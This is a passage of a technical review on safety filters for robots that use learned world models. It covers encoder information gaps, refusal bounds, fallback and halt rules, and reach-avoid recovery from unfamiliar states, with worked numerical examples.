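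The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials when its world model was trained on both ordinary and infrared images, but failed to in 85% of trials when the model was trained on ordinary images alone. Kim and colleagues call this an estimation gap, because one cannot tell from the latent state whether the constraint already holds.

In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty. The camera shows a spill after it happens but doesn't show whether one is coming, which makes this a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model estimated the probability of a spill at below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also received touch readings from the gripper made this mistake once.

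Kim and colleagues did not test an ensemble, but the Jensen–Rényi score should be of little help here. About half of the recorded bottles were empty, so the same image and the same tilt sometimes led to a spill and sometimes did not. All the predictors can learn the same wide distribution covering both outcomes, and the score is designed to discount that width. Similarly, if temperature leaves no trace in the latent state, the predicted and observed latent states can match while the wax overheats, so the distance between them would not reveal the failure.

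Before deployment, developers can measure how much safety information an encoder retains. Kim and colleagues train a simple classifier to predict the safety label from the encoder's output, and estimate the share of the label's uncertainty that the output removes. For the wax, that share is 0.22 with ordinary images and 0.80 with infrared. The classifier's accuracy with ordinary images is 87%, which would have looked acceptable on its own.

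They also tried two remedies for robots that have only an ordinary camera. For the wax, they trained the world model to reconstruct infrared images from ordinary ones. The filter then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but at widely varying temperatures and often earlier than necessary. The model had learned that lifting helps but still could not measure how hot the wax was.

For the rice, the filters were calibrated on recorded spills to let through about 12% of them. Both the filter with touch and the camera-only filter then let the arm pour from 14% of the full bottles. From empty bottles, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration made the camera-only filter safe by making it block most pours, whether the bottle was full or empty.

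### The refusals an encoder forces

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* puts a number on such refusals. Its measure is the overlap, the share of safe actions that lie in the same cell as a hazard. The proof that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse at least this share is short. Suppose 100 safe and 21 hazardous actions fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
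|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 20 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no hazard must refuse cells B and C, which contain 60 of the 100 safe actions. Refusing only those two cells is enough, so 60 is the fewest safe actions it can refuse. It refuses 50 of those 60 because of a single hazard in cell B.

The researchers measured the overlap in the ball maze described earlier, where a block changes position between episodes and appears only in the camera image. Each of the three filters accepts about 2% of hazards but uses a different encoder:

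| Encoder | Overlap | Pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model trained without safety labels | 0.96–0.97 | 0% | 30% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained on safety labels alone | 0.44–0.46 | 86% | 16% | 72% |

Each of the 600 pairs consists of two scenes that are identical except for the block, which makes the same push safe in one and hazardous in the other. The encoder trained without labels gave both scenes nearly the same latent state, although the block was in the image. Adding safety labels to the world model's training changed little. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, but 6% of its episodes ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1% or fewer for the other two.

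The bound applies only to filters that decide cell by cell. A trained classifier can separate actions within a cell, which is why the first filter refused 30% of safe actions rather than 96%. The overlap also depends on cell size. With twice as many cells, it falls to about 0.85 for the first encoder and 0.37 for the separate one, so it is better for comparing encoders than for predicting refusals. All the results come from one maze and one world model.

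If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, they also get the same uncertainty score, so lowering ε cannot separate them. Separating them requires an additional sensor or a better encoder.

### Warning before the step or after it

UNISafe computes its score before the robot moves, whereas the latent error can be measured only after the step. If an operator yanks a Jenga block and the tower collapses in that one movement, the error is measured only as the tower collapses. Cao and Bansal reduce this problem by starting each run with the full radius q_max, before any errors have been measured. Their filter also rescued many of the forceful throws, so a one-step delay evidently still left time to intervene in that task.

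The ensemble's score and the latent error complement each other. When an action is unfamiliar but the world hasn't changed, the ensemble's score rises in advance, while the latent error may not rise until it is too late to prevent the damage. When the action is familiar but the world has changed, as with ordinary steering in the slippery zone, the ensemble's score stays flat, but the latent error grows with every step and gives the fallback policy time to act.

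A filter could use both signals by keeping UNISafe's check that D(z, a_task) is at most ε and replacing the check on the predicted state's value with a check on the lowest value within the observed error radius. Cao and Bansal's filter takes about 40 milliseconds per step and UNISafe about 17, which together fit within the 67 milliseconds available to an arm running at 15 steps a second. But the combined filter would intervene whenever either check failed, so it would probably stall at least as often as UNISafe does. Neither Cao and Bansal nor Seo and colleagues report a test of such a filter.

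## What can the filter do once the robot is already in an unfamiliar state?

From any state in UNISafe's safe set, some confident action keeps the robot in the set. The equations don't provide a way back for a robot that is already outside. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts inside, but a bump to the arm, an uncertain step that the filter missed, or a new tablecloth can put it outside. They warn that the filter may then act at random or with false confidence, and may make the situation worse.

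If a bump puts the arm in an unfamiliar state, the arm may be able to move back to a pose that the recordings cover. A new tablecloth calls for a different response because it makes the images look strange wherever the arm goes. The filter cannot tell whether its latent state still matches the scene because its assurance covers only the robot's own representation of the world, as Nakamura and colleagues point out.

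Seo and Bajcsy train their filter against a simulated adversary, which relaxes part of the assumption, but the filter learns to withstand only pushes into states the data cover.

### Which way the fallback policy moves

Suppose somebody has knocked the Jenga arm into a pose beside the tower that no recording covers. Let κ = 1 and ε = 0.8, and let the classifier's margin be 0.6. The arm has three actions, all with invented uncertainties above the threshold:

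| Action | Predicted result | Uncertainty | Value, growing penalty | Value, flat penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold still | same pose | 1.0 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Retreat | clear of the tower, W = 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.3 | −1 |
| Sweep sideways | clear on the far side, W = 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.7 | −1 |

The value of an action is the smaller of the step's uncertainty margin and the W of the state it leads to. This minimum counts only the worst step of a route, so a thousand steps with uncertainty 1.0 score higher than one step with uncertainty 1.1. With the penalty κ(ε − u), which grows with uncertainty, the fallback policy therefore picks the least uncertain action and holds still. It makes the same choice at every later step, so the arm never returns to familiar states, although a single retreat would take it there.

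If holding still had an uncertainty of 1.2, the fallback would retreat. The growing penalty therefore leads the robot back to familiar states only when the route there has the least uncertain worst step. The penalty cannot rank the routes if the worst step on each has an uncertainty of 1.5, because every route then has a value of −0.7, however familiar its other steps are.

With the flat penalty, the three actions tie at −1, and nothing that happens after the step can raise that value. Discounting doesn't break the tie. Seo and colleagues train the actor with a bonus for randomness, so when actions tie, only the bonus affects the choice, and it rewards random movement. The growing penalty nearly ties the actions in a very strange scene, where all their scores approach the ceiling of 1.61. Scores of 1.55 and 1.60 give values of −0.75 and −0.80, and a modest error in the critic can reverse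 that order.

Outside the safe set, both penalties also trade off uncertainty against known failure, at a rate set by κ. Suppose a fourth action has an uncertainty of only 0.3, but the model predicts that it will topple the tower and leave the classifier's margin at −0.1. Its value is −0.1, the highest of the four under either penalty, so the fallback policy would knock the tower over.

These choices follow from an exact solution. The trained critic may lead to different ones, because its imagined runs all start from recorded observations and it gets little training in unfamiliar states.

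### One step of memory

The augmented state (z, u) stores only the uncertainty of the last step. Suppose a step with an uncertainty of 1.3 takes the arm to a state where W is 0.4. The value there is min{−0.5, 0.4} = −0.5. If the next step has an uncertainty of 0.2 and also ends where W is 0.4, the value returns to 0.4 and the filter treats the state as normal.

Handing control back is right if the arm really is back in a familiar pose. But the encoder may have mapped an unfamiliar scene to an ordinary latent state, and then the filter hands control back while the robot is still in an unfamiliar situation.

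If the state had a longer memory and stored the highest uncertainty so far, one false alarm would keep the value negative for the rest of the run. The Jenga calibration allows up to 10% of the steps in a familiar recording to exceed ε, so false alarms would be common.

*RESETTLE* (2026), a recovery method for robot policies, intervenes only after two consecutive scores exceed its threshold, and resets the count after each intervention. If 30 of 300 steps exceeded a threshold at random, only about three would immediately follow another, so the rule would trigger about three interventions instead of 30. The rule would prevent fewer interventions in practice because real exceedances tend to cluster.

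### Allow, fall back or halt

For a robot that may have left familiar ground, Seo and colleagues add a third outcome to the filter:

1. Execute the task action if V of the predicted next state exceeds δ.
2. Otherwise, execute the fallback action if its own uncertainty is at most ε.
3. Otherwise, halt and ask a human for help.

One argument is that a working filter should always have a confident fallback, so if even the fallback's step is uncertain, the robot has entered the unsafe set and cannot get out by itself.

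In the example with three actions, the fallback holds still with an uncertainty of 1.0, so the rule halts the arm. With the fourth action available, the fallback's uncertainty is only 0.3, so the rule lets the arm move and the robot topples the tower. To prevent this, the rule would need another condition, such as requiring that the classifier's margin in the predicted state isn't negative.

Seo and colleagues demonstrate the rule on the real Jenga tower. An operator unsafely pushes a block to the right while trying to grasp it. When only the target block's colour is new, the uncertainty stays below the threshold and the filter corrects the push. When the scene looks very different from the training data, the fallback's uncertainty exceeds the threshold and the arm stops. The arm also stops in several other altered scenes.

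These single examples show that the rule can distinguish a harmless change from a drastic one, but not how often it stops the arm unnecessarily or lets it continue in a scene the model represents incorrectly.

### When stopping is dangerous

A robot arm bolted to a table can usually stop without harm. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal argue that unfinished runs are less serious than failures because the system stays intact and the robot can continue.

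What the filter can do depends on what the robot was doing, because stopping is not always safe or possible. The toy car in Seo and colleagues' experiments cannot stop. The arm in Kim and colleagues' kitchen test has to lift a pan of wax before it overheats, so it cannot safely stop over the hotplate. A half-pulled Jenga block may be holding up the tower only while the gripper holds it. *Back to Base* (Begzadić, Shinde and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that has to reach its dock before its battery runs out, and hovering drains the battery.

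The world model's predictions don't support halting either. If holding still is one of the robot's actions, and the model predicts with low uncertainty that it leads into the safe set, then a confident fallback exists and the rule, given an exact value function, would not halt. So the rule halts only where the model does not confidently predict that holding still is safe. The engineer has to judge from knowledge of the machine and the task whether stopping is harmless.

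*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes recovery, an active return to a safe set, from merely suppressing the current action. It treats safe stopping, such as a car pulling over, as one form of recovery. It also recommends that evaluations report recovery success alongside false alarms and task success.

*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) instead keeps the robot moving. It estimates how much error unfamiliar sensor readings may have caused in the perception system and widens the filter's safety margin accordingly. Yun and Azizan tested it in simulation on a small racing car and a four-legged robot. This kind of margin needs a hazard with a known position, which a latent filter for spills or falling towers doesn't have.

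### Making the familiar safe set the target

Reach-avoid analysis offers a way to look for a route back. Take UNISafe's safe set as the target, so that the target margin is W(z), and count only known failures as forbidden. The recovery value R is then the smallest solution of

R(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max{ W(z), maxₐ R(f(z, a)) } }

R is not negative wherever the model predicts a route into the familiar safe set that avoids known failures. The route may cross unfamiliar states, because the equation has no uncertainty term of its own. Once the robot arrives, UNISafe's ordinary filter takes over again. (Seo and colleagues do not propose this.)

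A policy trained only to reach a target may fail to stay there, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (2024) explains. Here reaching the target is enough, because a robot in the familiar safe set can remain in it. A set with this property is called control invariant. Fontanari and colleagues note that the reach-avoid set of a control invariant target is also control invariant, and typically larger than the target.

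Every recovery to the safe set has to use at least one step that the model is unsure of, so a filter that allows only confident steps cannot bring the robot back. The safe set is by definition the largest set of known-safe states in which the robot can stay by taking confident steps. If a known-safe state outside it had a confident step into it, adding that state would give a larger such set, which contradicts the definition. Any state with a confident route back is therefore already in the safe set.

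The drawback is that the filter again counts imagined jumps as escapes. In the example, retreating leads to a W of 0.4 and the sideways sweep to one of 0.5, so R ranks the sweep higher if neither state leads anywhere better. But the sweep passes through the tower. The model's training data includes no such motion, and the model predicts that the arm will appear on the far side.

A looser uncertainty limit ε_r for the way back would exclude the wildest predictions:

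R(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max{ W(z), maxₐ min{ κ(ε_r − D(z, a)), R(f(z, a)) } } }

At ε_r = 1.2, retreating has value min{0.1, 0.4} = 0.1 and sweeping has value min{−0.3, 0.5} = −0.3, so the arm retreats. Holding still forever is no longer a good option, because the arm would never reach the target. If ε_r = ε, the recovery set shrinks to the safe set, and if ε_r is above the maximum score, the limit has no effect. Familiar recordings can't be used to calibrate a value in between, because they contain no recoveries from unfamiliar states. The engineer would need to run test recoveries, probably in a simulator.

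The filter also needs to favor a prompt retreat. Waiting one step before retreating scores almost the same as retreating at once. With Hsu and colleagues' discounting at γ = 0.9999, the difference in the example is 0.00003, far smaller than a trained critic's error, so the arm could keep delaying its retreat. Begzadić and colleagues avoid this with a value function that also depends on the time left. A state counts as safe only if the system can still reach the target by the deadline, and the filter changes the controller's commands as little as possible while keeping the system in such states.

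A deadline would also help with the new tablecloth. No arm movement can bring the old images back, but the model may predict that one will. Berger and colleagues found that in imagined runs from unfamiliar states, the ensemble's uncertainty soon fell to the level of familiar ones. R could therefore be high even when the robot can't recover. If the real uncertainty hasn't dropped by the deadline, the robot should stop trying to recover and halt, if halting is safe.

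### What exists so far

Nobody seems to have published this reach-avoid recovery inside a latent world model. Begzadić and colleagues tested their filter on a cart-pole with known dynamics, and Fontanari and colleagues learned their values from a simulator.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. Its method learns the system's dynamics with a Gaussian process, a model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction. The filter allows the learner's action only if, with probability at least 1 − εₜ, a backup controller could then return the system to a control-invariant set within N steps without violating a constraint. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 steps, each step may carry a risk of 0.001%.

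In this method, uncertainty widens the region where the system might be, and that region must stay clear of the constraints. The filter can therefore accept an uncertain route across open ground, which UNISafe would reject. However, someone must supply a linear backup controller and its invariant set in advance, which is hard to do for a latent state with 1,536 entries. The guarantee also assumes that the system starts in the invariant set. The filter checks that the robot can return before it leaves, so it does not guarantee recovery if a bump puts the robot in an unfamiliar state.

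Another recent filter gives no guidance in unfamiliar states. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) trains a filter inside an ensemble model to avoid both failures and uncertain regions. Each imagined run earns 1 per step and ends with the same fixed penalty whether it enters a failure or an uncertain region, so the filter policy never practises beyond that point. The familiar region grows from one training round to the next as new data come in. This helps a robot that can keep collecting data safely, but not one already in an unfamiliar state.

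Cao and Bansal's filter can recover from unfamiliar states because it does not treat them as failures. In the simulated vase task, its fallback policy retracted the arm, the safety value rose and the task policy resumed, while UNISafe often stalled in states it could not leave. The fallback policy relies on the original world model to find a way back, so that route can also be wrong.

Other methods learn recovery from demonstrations instead of predictions. *SEVI* (2026) trains a recovery policy on recorded corrections and keeps it close to them. High risk or lack of data triggers the policy, but its objective doesn't include uncertainty. *RESETTLE* looks up similar moments in successful demonstrations and uses them to guide the correction. Neither method has to predict a route through unfamiliar states, but both depend on demonstrations that resemble the robot's situation.

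The task policy may be unable to continue after the robot reaches the filter's safe set. *RoboRecover* (2026) tested robot policies on the same tasks from their normal starting positions and from states reached through earlier deviations. Every policy did worse from the deviated states, some by much more than others. A recovery target should therefore contain only states that are both in the safe set and familiar to the task policy. The robot would have to travel further to reach them, but it could then finish the task.
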